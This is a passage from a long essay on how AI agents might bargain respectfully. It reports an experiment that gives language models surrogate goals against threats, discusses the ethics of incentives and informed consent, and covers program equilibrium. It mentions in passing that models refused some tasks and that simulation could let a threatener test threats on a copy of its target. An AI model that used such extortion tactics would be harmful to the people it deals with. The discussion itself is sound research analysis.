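The April 2026 experiment by Oesterheld and his co-authors tested whether language models could treat a threat to burn money as they would an ordinary threat. GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios, which the researchers checked and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about him or to burn the amount that spreading them would cost. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how often the model yielded. They tried four methods:

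- **Prompting:** they explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** they trained the model further on examples in which the response to a threat of burning matched the response to an ordinary threat.
- **Three-step scaffolding:** separate prompts asked the model to detect a threat of burning, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation.
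- **Scaffolding with a tuned translator:** they used the same three steps but trained a model specifically for the translation.

In the scaffolded versions, the prompt that produces the final response doesn't mention surrogate goals. If it did, the model might notice that burning the money would do no real harm and refuse, which is the same temptation Bob faces.

Fine-tuning matched the responses to ordinary threats most closely, and three-step scaffolding was a close second. Both did much better than prompting, as did scaffolding with the tuned translator. However, GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that three-step scaffolding produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

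Scaffolding had the fewest side effects. The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but no one made a threat. In these scenarios, three-step scaffolding changed the models' chance of acting to save the money by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points. Prompting changed it by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned in writing first and by more than 10 when it didn't.

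Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on general ability tests, mainly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores did not fall. Fine-tuning and scaffolding had little or no effect on these scores. Neither method made models more likely to yield to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, but results with prompting varied by model.

The researchers used November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were already about two years old or more when the paper appeared. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024. Newer models might follow the simple prompt better, or they might more readily identify the surrogate as harmless and refuse.

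The experiment tested only the target's behavior. The researchers wrote the threats in advance, so no threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate or whether to threaten it. The models could only yield or refuse, whereas a real business might answer hostile ads with its own publicity campaign. Such a campaign would be no use against a threat to burn money, so designers would have to decide what it means for an agent to respond to both threats in the same way.

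## What makes bargaining respectful

Surrogate goals and the acceptance rule both work by shaping what the other party will find profitable. A commenter under *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)* objected to this approach, even when it leads to cooperation. The commenter argued that an agent manipulates its partner if it gets its way by "messing with the world" until the partner's values favor what the agent wants. They preferred negotiation, which they described as a dialogue that helps each side make an informed choice, but said they could not define it formally.

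Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. To incentivize someone is to arrange the world so that, given what she values, she will want to do what you want.
2. Arranging the world in this way is manipulative, even if she ends up better off.
3. Agents who respect each other do not manipulate each other or consent to manipulation.
4. Therefore, agents who respect each other do not give each other incentives.

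### Prices and penalties

The first step applies to many ordinary exchanges. A baker who charges $4 for a loaf, for example, has arranged the world so that a hungry passer-by will want to give her $4. If that is manipulation, so is nearly all trade, which the commenter does not object to.

Now suppose the baker also owns the only path to the bus stop. She has always left it open, but one day she closes it to anyone who hasn't bought a loaf. Closing the path benefits her only by selling bread, and it leaves someone who needs the bus worse off than if she had never tried to sell him any. Charging for bread is different, because she would rather keep a loaf than give it away, and a passer-by who doesn't want one is no worse off for having seen the price.

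Purpose alone doesn't separate the two, though. A shop owner and a builder may agree that the builder will forfeit $200 for each day he finishes late. The clause's only purpose is to influence the builder, but he agreed to it, and may even have proposed it to win the job, so he has no grounds to complain when it influences him.

The commenter approves of an incentive when the process that produced it took into account what a respectful negotiation with them would have produced. The builder's clause meets this standard because he negotiated it. The price of bread meets it if the baker and her customers would have settled on about $4 if they had negotiated. The closed path doesn't meet it, because nobody would agree to give up a path he already uses for nothing.

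This large concession replaces a ban on incentives with a ban on incentives that the other side would not have accepted in a respectful negotiation. The new version is more plausible, but it relies heavily on the word "respectful", which the commenter couldn't define. It also doesn't yet rule out robbery, since a man with a gun to his head would agree, after a calm and honest discussion, to hand over $50. To rule this out, the imagined negotiation has to start from the situation before the gun came out, so the commenter needs a fall-back outcome, as Nash did.

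### Incentives as trade and as power

A sceptic might reject the second step outright on the grounds that an incentive is a voluntary trade that satisfies both parties. The Times Higher Education review of *Strings Attached*, a 2011 book by the political theorist Ruth Grant, makes this case. Grant had already argued in *Ethics and Incentives* (2006) that incentives can also be seen as a form of power because, like coercion and persuasion, they are a way for some people to get others to do what they want.

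An act can be a use of power and still be right. A Cato Institute review of the book explains that a homeowner may rightly use a gun to drive out an intruder, while a young man may wrongly use only charm to get a rich widow's money. Grant judges each use of power by whether its purpose is legitimate, whether the response is voluntary, and how it affects the character of the people involved.

One of her cases, plea bargaining, shows why voluntariness isn't enough. Suppose a defendant has a 30% chance of being convicted and serving 10 years. He cares only about the expected time in prison, which is three years, so he turns down a plea deal of four years. The prosecutor then adds charges that she would not otherwise have brought, which doubles the possible sentence. The expected time is now six years, so he takes the deal. He chose freely between his options, but the prosecutor made one of them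 worse so that he would choose the other.

Another worry, under the standard of character, is that an incentive may change the people who accept it. West Virginia pays married couples on welfare an extra $100 a month to strengthen marriage. A couple can decline the money, and the purpose may be good, but people who stay together for $100 may come to think of their marriage differently. The Russell Sage Foundation's *An Interview with Ruth Grant* describes her as asking whether the constant use of incentives undermines active, autonomous citizenship. Effects on character matter more in schools, families and long working relationships than in a single sale between strangers.

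If Grant is right, the second step is too strong, because giving someone an incentive is an exercise of power that needs to be justified and often is.

### Using someone respectfully

The third step resembles Kant's prohibition on treating people merely as means. But people often use each other without doing wrong, as when someone waits tables or a student learns from a professor (Kerstein 2019, *Treating persons as means*). Kerstein notes that philosophers since Kant have struggled to say when using someone becomes wrong.

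Each party to a negotiation wants the other to do something for him. The other party is therefore a possible means to his ends, but also a person to whom he has duties. Cohen (2001), in *When People are the Means*, calls this the "object-subject tension" and argues that the duty to respect people still holds during a negotiation, including when lawyers negotiate for their clients. Respect in this sense requires a negotiator to give proper weight to the fact that the other party also has aims and makes choices. It doesn't require him to admire the other party or give up his own aims.

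Many people who teach negotiation have recommended manipulation instead. Luban (1985), in *Bargaining and Compromise*, reviewed popular manuals that present everyone as an adversary, from your credit card company to your own child, and negotiation as essentially a set of manipulative techniques. The commenter's contrast between negotiation and manipulation is therefore a proposal about how people should negotiate, not a description of how they usually do.

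### Arguing and bargaining

The political theorist Jon Elster makes a distinction closer to the commenter's. In a 1995 essay, published in French as Elster (2005), *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, he distinguishes arguing from bargaining as ways of reaching agreement. People who argue try to persuade each other with reasons they claim are valid, while people who bargain exchange threats and promises and claim only that these are credible. What the commenter calls negotiation is more like Elster's arguing than his bargaining.

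Real negotiations mix threats with argument. At the Philadelphia Convention of 1787, which drafted the US Constitution, some states got their way on slavery by threatening to leave the union. Other delegates reasoned about how each rule would affect future officeholders. Workers who are legally barred from striking can still take part in wage talks. Even when a strike is possible, the two sides often debate facts such as the firm's finances, pay in other occupations and expected inflation. Elster remarks that nobody can bargain over such facts, any more than over tomorrow's weather.

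Negotiators can also use reasons as a disguise. Elster describes some who present threats as warnings, and others who present self-interested demands as matters of principle. He calls the effect of this second habit the "civilizing force of hypocrisy", a phrase that *Argumentative hypocrisy and constituent debates* takes up. Damele's *Argumentation, negotiation and persuasion in constitution-making processes* quotes a passage in which even purely selfish parties may be "forced or induced" to speak the language of impartial argument. Using that language can then constrain them. For example, a union that demands a 5% raise because workers at a neighbouring plant got 5% will find it awkward to dismiss the comparison the next year, when those workers get 1%.

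Arguing and bargaining also call for opposite attitudes to changing one's mind. The kind of bargainer Schelling describes gains by making it hard for himself to back down. The delegates in Philadelphia met in secret to make it easier to change their minds. Madison later explained that if members had committed themselves publicly, they would have felt bound to hold their ground for the sake of consistency, whereas in private nobody felt obliged to keep an opinion that no longer convinced him.

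### What may be put at stake

Some threats are easier to tolerate than others. Elster points out that when a government threatens to dissolve parliament, or legislators threaten to obstruct a bill, they are diverting powers that the political system gave them, not threatening anyone's life, reputation or money.

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed a more general limit. He argued that utility theory lacks a concept of boundaries, meaning whatever separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin or a country's border. Boundaries could help define the fall-back outcome if talks fail, in which each side keeps what lies within its own boundary and leaves the other's alone. A negotiator would then break the rule if he used his power over the other party outside the talks to reward or punish what she does in them.

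Boundaries might also explain how disputes escalate. If two parties can't agree while respecting each other's usual boundaries, they may bargain again with narrower and narrower ones, moving from trade towards conflict. On this view, a trade embargo, a blockade and an invasion are successive stages of escalation.

The proposal has trouble when people disagree about where a boundary lies, as upstream and downstream farmers do about a river. It also seems to permit blackmail. Someone who has learned of a politician's affair may be free either to tell the newspapers or to keep quiet, so he crosses no boundary by doing either. The objectionable part is his offer to keep quiet for $10,000.

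### Four candidate norms

These ideas suggest four norms for an agent that wants to bargain respectfully:

1. Create no harm for leverage, and do not put an existing power to harm to that use.
2. Leave the other side free to refuse and end up at the fall-back outcome, no worse off than if you had never approached them.
3. Give reasons for what you ask, of a kind you would accept from the other side.
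4. Do not exploit the way the other side makes decisions.

The ban on leverage applies to the closed path, the extra charges and the blackmailer. The requirement that people be free to refuse adds a baseline to Grant's standard of voluntariness, and people can lack this freedom even where refusing is legal. For example, Samin suggested that people who think their taxes are unfair can move to another country, but a reader replied that American citizens owe tax even if they live abroad.

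Like Elster's work, an argument by the philosopher Christine Korsgaard supports giving reasons. She thinks morality concerns how people relate to each other when they do something together, and that their task is to find reasons they can share. Moral philosophers, she thinks, have wrongly treated it as a matter of what one person does to or for another. The builder and the shop owner made their penalty clause together, whereas closing the path is something the baker does to her customers.

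The rule against exploiting the other side's decisions comes most directly from the commenter's complaint. One way to apply it is to ask whether an offer would still be worth making to someone who reasoned perfectly. A fair trade would be, but a threat that has some downside for the threatener is worth making only if he expects the target to decide in a way that rewards it.

### Selling a van

A plumber is selling his old van to a florist. A dealer has offered him $6,000 for it. The florist could buy a similar van elsewhere for $9,000, but the plumber's van needs $400 of new tyres, so she would pay him up to $8,600. If they split the $2,600 gain from the sale equally, the price is $7,300.

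The table shows how the plumber could get more. In the second and third rows, the price is halfway between the least he would take and the most she would then pay.

| What the plumber does | Most the florist would pay | Price | Norm he breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargains openly | $8,600 | $7,300 | None |
| Says he will post false reviews of her shop, which would cost her $2,000, unless she buys | $10,600 | $8,300 | Create no harm for leverage |
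| Strings her along until the other van has gone and the next one costs $10,000 | $9,600 | $7,800 | Leave refusal possible at the fall-back outcome |
| Asks $10,800 because he knows she always splits the difference, and she has offered $6,200 | $8,600 | $8,500 | Do not exploit her way of deciding |

The false reviews would cost him nothing to write, and threatening her with them is worth $1,000 to him, half the harm they would do to her. Stalling is subtler because he never threatens her. If he had needed a few days to find the registration papers, the same delay would have been bad luck. He would have no reason to open at $10,800 with a buyer who ignored opening prices.

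Giving reasons matters most for the tyres. If the florist hadn't noticed the worn tread, she would have valued the van at $9,000, and an equal split would have set the price at $7,500. Pointing it out lowers the price by $200, and the plumber can check that she is right. (How much he must tell her if she doesn't look is a question about informed choice.) Once they agree on every fact, they still have $2,600 to divide. He may say that he needs the money, and she may say that she has driven 40 miles to see the van. An equal split is a natural place to stop because each can offer the same reason for it.

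Suppose they settle on $7,300 and agree that he will take $50 off for every day he is late handing over the van. This is clearly an incentive, and it meets all four norms because she asked for it openly and he could have said no.

### Are the norms too vague?

The commenter had no formal account of respect, and the four norms don't provide one. Two observers could disagree about whether the plumber is exploiting the florist by asking for $10,800 or just starting high. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "equilibrium"*, a post about how AI systems might bargain, advises against relying on intuitions about what agents would consider "exploitative". It recommends spelling out which commitments the agents expect to have good consequences. The florist would then ask whether she expects to do better by splitting the difference or by naming her own figure and ignoring his, which would help her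 whether or not he has wronged her.

Precise rules for respect are harder to find. The ROSE value, for example, rewards both a baker who withholds bread until someone pays and a threatener whose trap goes off if the victim keeps his cake. The norms can distinguish the trap from the withheld bread, but only on the assumption that the cake belonged to the victim and the bread to the baker. That assumption is a boundary, which people have to settle before they can calculate anything. Courts can apply loose ideas such as duress and good faith case by case, but an agent that must fix its policy before it meets anyone has a harder job.

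### Dealing with someone ruthless

An agent that follows the norms gives up some power. If the florist threatened the plumber's business with equally damaging false reviews, the two threats would cancel out and the price would go back to $7,300. She won't do this, so following the norms could cost her $1,000.

The norms restrict how she treats him, but they don't require her to put up with his threat. She can refuse to deal at all, or she can use the acceptance rule. If she refuses, the plumber gets $6,000 from the dealer. He would gain $1,300 more than that from the fair price and $2,300 more if his threat worked. She can therefore pay $8,300 a little under 57% of the time without making the threat more profitable than the fair price. If he always carries out the threat when she refuses, she ends up about $700 worse off on average than if she had never met him, while always paying would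 leave her $300 better off. Both figures leave out the effect on future sellers, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that successful bargaining, unlike giving in to extortion, gives others no incentive to harm you.

According to Menkel-Meadow, who defends negotiation as a moral process, some writers hold that it is wrong to negotiate with parties one can't trust, such as terrorists, because doing so grants them legitimacy. Others would always leave negotiation open, especially where the alternative may be violence. They point out that full trust may never develop in some ordinary dealings, such as buying used goods.

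A middle course is for agents to use the same basic procedure with everyone but be generous only to those who return it. In the *Planecrash* passage that Samin quotes, children who are unsure what is fair sometimes offer an extra sweet, and a child who thinks she has received too much may toss one back. Samin says the procedure would be the same among true aliens, except that nobody would toss sweets back.

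A cleverer counterpart may be more dangerous than a ruthless one, because the weaker party may not notice that anything is wrong. bengr, a LessWrong user, quotes an imagined conversation in which an AI assistant says that the assistants all use a protocol that puts smarter and less smart agents on an equal footing. It adds that people with weaker assistants would never accept a protocol that put them at a disadvantage. The stronger side therefore has a selfish reason to agree to a fair protocol, provided the weaker side can recognize a bad one and refuse it. bengr asked what such a protocol would look like, but the conversation doesn't specify one.

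### Enforcement without incentives?

The most damaging objection to the commenter's original position is that people need a reason to keep the norms. If the florist tells other tradesmen about the plumber's false reviews, or a website bans him for posting them, that gives him an incentive to keep the norms. One of Samin's readers made this point more generally about punishment. If preventing crime is in people's interest, and a society of ordinary people can prevent it by punishing criminals, a society of cleverer people should be able to make punishment work at least as well. The reader wasn't sure that greater intelligence always helps in this way, but didn't trust the opposite assumption either.

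Samin replied that a society of smart people would overthrow a government that did something unfair instead of giving in to its threats. That deals with unjust laws, but it doesn't explain how the same people would stop a thief from breaking a just law.

The commenter's concession suggests a better answer. People who did not yet know whether they would be buyers or sellers would probably agree to a rule that punishes false reviews, so enforcing it respects the plumber even though he would now prefer to escape it. This answer works less well for strangers who share no rules and have never had a chance to agree on any. They can still refuse to deal, which leaves each side where it started, and they can say in advance when they will refuse. But a seller who hears this will adjust his price, so the announcement still works as an incentive.

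*To Boldly Code*, a work of fiction, describes two negotiating programs that exchange conditions before they agree on anything. Bob's program offers Alice the equivalent of $48 out of $100. Alice's program has already sent conditions that limit Bob to what he allows her, and each program also subtracts a two-cent penalty to encourage the two to converge. Alice and Bob each end up with $47.98, and $4.04 is wasted. If Bob's program had allowed Alice $50, he would have got $50 too. The matching limit and the penalty serve only as incentives, but both sides apply them openly, and both people still do far better than they would without a deal. If Alice's program had dropped them out of respect for Bob, he could have kept $52 and would have had good reason to offer her $48 again.

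## What an informed choice requires

The florist noticed the worn tyres on the plumber's van herself. If she had missed them, she would have paid $200 more, and people may disagree about whether the plumber would have wronged her by keeping quiet. Medical ethicists have studied a similar question at length, because doctors need patients' informed consent before treating them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is fully informed when the patient is capable of deciding, has heard and understood the facts, and agrees voluntarily.

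The florist's agreement means little unless she knows the terms, her real alternatives, what the plumber will do if she refuses, and how he is trying to influence her. This is true even though he has no duty to look after her as a doctor looks after a patient.

### What the florist has to know

The tyres affect only the price, but a worse defect could make the sale pointless. Suppose the gearbox is about to fail and a new one costs $3,000. The van is then worth at most $5,600 to the florist, less than the $6,000 the dealer will pay for it in any condition. If she buys it for $7,300 without knowing about the gearbox, she ends up $1,700 worse off than if she had bought the other van.

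The law has three standards for how much a doctor must disclose. Under the professional standard, the plumber would have to mention whatever sellers of used vans usually mention, which might not be much. Under the reasonable person standard, he would have to mention anything a reasonable buyer would find relevant, including the tyres and the gearbox. The individual standard might also require him to say that a previous owner died in the van, if that would matter to this florist. A seller can't guess a stranger's private concerns, so the reasonable person standard seems the fairest here, provided he also answers her questions honestly.

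Telling someone a fact doesn't ensure that she understands it. Some consent forms list so many risks that patients can't take them in, and a seller could mention the gearbox problem on page 12 of a list of minor faults. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that a person must understand what she is authorizing. However, Bromwich and Millum (2013) hold that consent can be valid even if she doesn't understand everything the other party ought to disclose. If the plumber clearly mentioned the tyres while the florist was admiring the paintwork, the sale could still be valid.

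Neither has to reveal the worst price they would accept. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers settings in which a person who reveals her private information can expect terms no better for her than no deal. If the florist admitted that she would pay up to $8,600, the plumber could ask for $8,590 and refuse to go lower. She can choose well without knowing about the dealer's offer, because a sale to the dealer would leave her free to buy the other van. But if the plumber plans to post false reviews if she refuses, she can't judge the consequences of refusing without knowing about the plan.

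Knowing how someone is trying to influence you often weakens the influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics such as charm, exaggeration and making someone feel guilty. The plumber's high opening price works only while the florist doesn't realize that he chose it to exploit her habit of splitting the difference.

*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) examines a harder case, in which someone argues for a conclusion he sincerely and reasonably believes but leaves out a true fact because he fears it would mislead his listener. Suppose the plumber's van is reliable, but the model has a bad reputation because of an engine fitted in other years. He doesn't mention the reputation, in case his listener wrongly concludes that his van is unreliable. She may end up with a more accurate view of the van, but he has decided for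 her which evidence she can handle. He could instead mention the reputation and explain why it doesn't apply.

### Informed but not free

A person can know all of this and still not be free to refuse.

| | He leaves her free to refuse | He threatens to harm her if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **She knows the relevant facts** | An open sale, after her mechanic has inspected the van | A robber who shows her that his gun is loaded |
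| **She does not know them** | A fair-looking price for a van with a failing gearbox | A robber with a toy gun |

Better information would help the buyer of the faulty van and the victim of the toy gun, but not the victim of the loaded gun. That robber wants her to be well informed, because his threat works only if she believes it.

The robber with the toy gun arguably coerces his victim, even though the victim could safely refuse. A similar problem arises in medical ethics when a doctor asks her own patient to join a study she runs. The patient may worry that his care will suffer if he declines. Many people regard his consent as involuntary even if the worry is unfounded and the doctor did nothing to encourage it. The case for calling the robber's victim coerced is stronger, because the robber creates the fear deliberately.

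Having only bad alternatives is different from facing a threat. Suppose a poor man can get a life-saving drug only by joining an unpleasant trial. Some writers say he has no real choice, so his consent is not voluntary. But a rich patient who must take an equally unpleasant drug or die has no better choice, and nobody thinks her doctor should withhold it. According to one proposal, consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly removes options. A florist whose old van has broken down can then still freely accept a plumber's price, unless the plumber broke the van. But the proposal doesn't explain why the poor man's decision about the trial would seem freer if the researchers gave him the drug whether or not he joined, even though their original offer took nothing away from him.

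Information is therefore not sufficient for respectful bargaining, and it isn't strictly necessary either, because people can decline it. Many patients would rather not hear about risks they can do little about. A doctor may sometimes respect that, but she must not lie to them. The florist could also agree to buy the van without inspecting it, at a lower price. Respectful bargaining does require that people be able to find out the terms and the consequences of refusing, and that nobody deceive them about either.

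### Fights that neither side wants

Secrecy can also hurt the people who keep the secrets. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states that have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives the winner the whole $100. If each has a 50% chance of winning, war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30 to fighting. But if each is certain it will win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

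Less extreme overconfidence can have the same result. If the two sides put their own chances of winning at p and r, they will insist on at least 100p − 20 and 100r − 20, respectively. A division can satisfy both only if p + r is at most 1.4.

| Each side's estimate of its own chance | What each expects from war | What remains of the $100 if both get that much |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $30 | $40 |
| 65% | $45 | $10 |
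| 70% | $50 | $0 |
| 75% | $55 | $10 short |
| 100% | $80 | $60 short |

Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would make the same estimate of a war's likely outcome. If they disagree, each must know something the other doesn't, and both could gain by sharing it. He therefore looks for the cause of war in whatever stops them from sharing what they know.

Two sides that agreed on their odds of winning a war could avoid it by each taking a share of the prize equal to its chance of winning. DiGiovanni calls this a "mock fight" deal in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. For example, if a large country had an 80% chance of beating a small one in a war over $100, it would get $80 from the deal instead of the $60 it could expect from war, and the small country would get $20 instead of nothing.

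Now suppose the small country says that it has secretly built up its army and has a 50% chance of winning. If this is true, it expects $30 from war and will refuse $20. But it would say the same if its army were still weak, because the large country might believe it and give it $50. If the large country has no way to check, it learns nothing from the claim. It can offer $30, which avoids war in either case and leaves it with $70. Or it can offer $20, which leaves it with $80 if the army is weak but starts a war worth $30 to it if the army is strong. The lower offer is better for the large country if it thinks the chance of a strong army is below one in five. If it makes that offer and the army is strong, the two countries fight and waste $40.

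Fearon finds this pattern in the crisis that led to the First World War. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to say this whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A country can make its warning more credible by mobilizing its troops, because a less determined country might be afraid to do so. But mobilizing can bring war closer.

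In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. If the Russians put their own chance at 95%, the two estimates add up to 145%, which would be too high for a deal at the costs of war in Fearon's example. Japan had better intelligence about both armies and was willing to compromise. But the Russians would have had little reason to believe Japanese claims, and explaining in detail how Japan planned to win would have helped them prepare.

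*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, accepts that his conditions are necessary for war but denies that they are sufficient. States nearly always have secrets and reasons to bluff, but they seldom fight. On this view, whether a particular dispute leads to war is effectively random.

### The advantages of not knowing

In these examples, each side would gain if the other could see the truth. But a negotiator can sometimes do better by knowing less. Schelling observed that a firm can use a collection agency to send messages to its debtors without hearing their pleas or threats. A debtor who might have talked the firm into accepting half then has no chance to do so.

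In another example, from the post *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, two people parachute into the mountains and have to meet. Each knows only his own position, and one has a radio that can transmit but not receive. He announces which hill he is on and sits down, so the other has to walk for two days to reach him. He later admits that he broke the receiver on purpose. If both had broken their receivers, they would have been playing Chicken, and each might have waited on his own hill. A commenter thought that in real life he would probably have broken the transmitter too, or described the hill so badly that his partner went to a different one.

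Choosing not to learn something can work as well as a binding commitment. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) studies games in which a better-informed person sends a message to someone who then chooses between two actions. In the simple games it covers, the receiver does as well by limiting in advance what she can learn from the message as by committing herself to a response. The result doesn't cover more complex choices, and ignorance can also do harm. Suppose a debtor can pay $600 of the $1,000 he owes, but will go bankrupt and pay nothing if the agency insists on the full amount. An agency that can't hear this is protected from bluffs, but it will also miss a true warning and a useful offer, and lose the $600.

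Updateless agents get a similar advantage by ignoring what they learn about an opponent's demands, without having to block their ears. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a more drastic way to get this advantage in *Reasons and Persons*. A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him call the police, who are at least 15 minutes away. The robber says that he will shoot the man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe within five minutes. Opening it would be dangerous, because the robber might kill the whole family to stop them from describing his car. But if the man refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that he is serious.

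The man swallows a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He reels about the room and says, "I love my children. So please kill them." When the robber tortures him, he says it is agony and asks the robber to go on. Neither threats nor torture can now make him open the safe, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying. The robber also has less reason to kill him, because a man in this state is unlikely to write down the car's number.

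The man still hears the threat after taking the drug, but it no longer influences him. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. A follower of functional decision theory might say that a man who would refuse anyway doesn't need the drug, but seeing him reel about the room is much better evidence that he will refuse than anything he could say about his decision theory. The drug is risky because the man might hurt his children himself, though he has no gun. It works only because the robber wants the gold more than he wants to hurt anyone.

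### Revealing a secret on conditions

A party may want to prove one fact without giving away another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war, one of which may have a strong army, as in the example above. But that country also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who came to assess its army would discover where it is.

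Suppose the large country would gain $10 by raiding the right place, which would cost the small country $25, and would lose $15 by raiding the wrong one. Guessing would lose it $2.50 on average, so it raids only if its inspectors have found the weak point. A small country with a strong army that let the inspectors in would get $50 from the mock-fight deal but lose $25 in the raid. That leaves $25, which is less than the $30 it expects from war, so it keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries may fight.

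Without the weak point, the secret would probably have come out. A country with a strong army would let the inspectors in, so keeping them out would be a sign of weakness. Economists call this unravelling. It can fail if disclosure is expensive or if others are not sure that a silent party could prove anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022) that it can also fail without either problem, so being able to reveal information doesn't always lead to disclosure.

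Their solution is to make disclosure depend on what the other side has committed to do. Each country acts through a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other's device. The small country's device admits inspectors only if the large country's device will pay the $50 and not raid. Otherwise, it keeps the weak point secret and goes to war. If both use suitable devices, each country gets $50 instead of $30.

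DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it without revealing their private information to it. In some games, conditional commitments alone can't produce an efficient outcome, because players would lie about their private information. These devices act on verified disclosures, so players can't lie.

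Two programs that each disclose only if the other does could simulate each other forever. In the paper, each program avoids this by cooperating unconditionally with a small probability ε, using a shared random signal so that both do so together. This makes the programs slightly exploitable, but a player can gain at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) by cheating, where u is the most that any player could get. With ε at 1% and u at $100, that is about $2.

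Revealing a secret in this way is safe only under demanding conditions:

- The recipient has committed itself to how it will use the information, and the discloser can check this first.
- The program that the recipient shows is the one that actually controls its behaviour.
- Nobody can fake a disclosure.
- Inspecting a program doesn't expose the secrets inside it.

To meet the last condition, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of two AI agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's full code but can report only what their devices have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

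They acknowledge that today's institutions and AI systems are not transparent enough for this. Agents built on separately trained neural networks may be unable to understand each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) likewise objects that sharing source code may be impractical. Letting others look inside is also risky. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites earlier work showing that simulation can help agents cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible. For example, a threatener could try out threats on a simulated target until it found one that worked.

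Transparency doesn't remove unfair outcomes either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that any pair of fixed choices that is an equilibrium of the original game remains one no matter how much the programs can see of each other. In Chicken, a program that always holds course and one that always swerves are still in equilibrium when each can read the other completely. Similarly, the two countries' devices could support $50 each, but they could also support $69 for the large country and $31 for the small one. The countries can prove every fact about their armies and still go to war over which division to write into the devices.

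## Whether agents reasoning about each other are negotiating

The two countries' devices can arrive at $50 each without meeting or exchanging messages, because each device reads the other before it acts. The commenter on *How to Give in to Threats without incentivizing them* who objected to incentives wrote in the same comment that a negotiation need not happen in "literal time and space", since agents can think about each other in a way that resembles one. They cared about whether the logical process behind an agent's choice was respectful.

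A process of this kind is a logical dialogue, in which agents settle terms by reasoning about, simulating or reading each other, without exchanging messages. Whether it is also a negotiation depends on what a negotiation has to include, which the commenter didn't say. An open sale of the plumber's van has five features that one can look for elsewhere:

1. Each side's terms respond to the other's.
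2. Either side can refuse and be no worse off than before.
3. Either side can answer an offer with a different one.
4. They share the facts that matter, such as the state of the tyres.
5. Each of them actually consents to the final terms.

A negotiation can lack some of these features. The Ultimatum Game allows no counter-offers, and people still call it bargaining. But if neither side's terms depend on the other's, each is acting alone. Freedom to refuse and actual consent bear more on whether the process is respectful than on whether it is a negotiation.

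### Programs that read each other

In an interview, *49 – Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each of two players either takes $1 or gives the other $3. Whatever the other does, a player gets $1 more by taking, so two self-interested players both take and get $1 each, though they would get $3 each if both gave.

Suppose each player submits a computer program that chooses for them, and each program can read the other's source code. Oesterheld's practical example is a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide how much to donate.

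The simplest cooperative program gives if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise takes. McAfee described such a program in 1984, Howard described one in 1988, and Tennenholtz reproduced the result in 2004. If both players submit this program, each gets $3. A player who switches to a different program gets at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch.

Cooperation that depends on two programs being identical is fragile. The 2016 paper *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one program is enough to make the other defect. Programs written separately are therefore unlikely to cooperate unless the people writing them first agree on the exact text. In that case, the people negotiate when they agree on the text, and the programs only enforce the result.

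Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program called FairBot that depends on what the other program does, not on how someone wrote it. FairBot gives if it can prove that the other program will give to it, and otherwise takes. It is hard to see at first what two FairBots would do, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot gives, and B the statement that the second gives. The argument is then:

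1. By design, B is true if A is provable, and A is true if B is provable.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both are true.
3. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself.
4. The system therefore proves "A and B", each program finds the proof, and both give.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. As long as the proof system is sound, FairBot never gives to a program that takes from it. The 2016 paper extends this kind of cooperation to programs with limited computing power. But a program has to be simple enough for others to prove things about it, which may be impossible for a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

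### Simulation with a way out

Programs can also run each other to predict what the other will do, but if each keeps running the other, neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) prevents this with the same remedy as the conditional disclosures described earlier. With a small probability ε, its program gives without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program against itself and copies what that program does.

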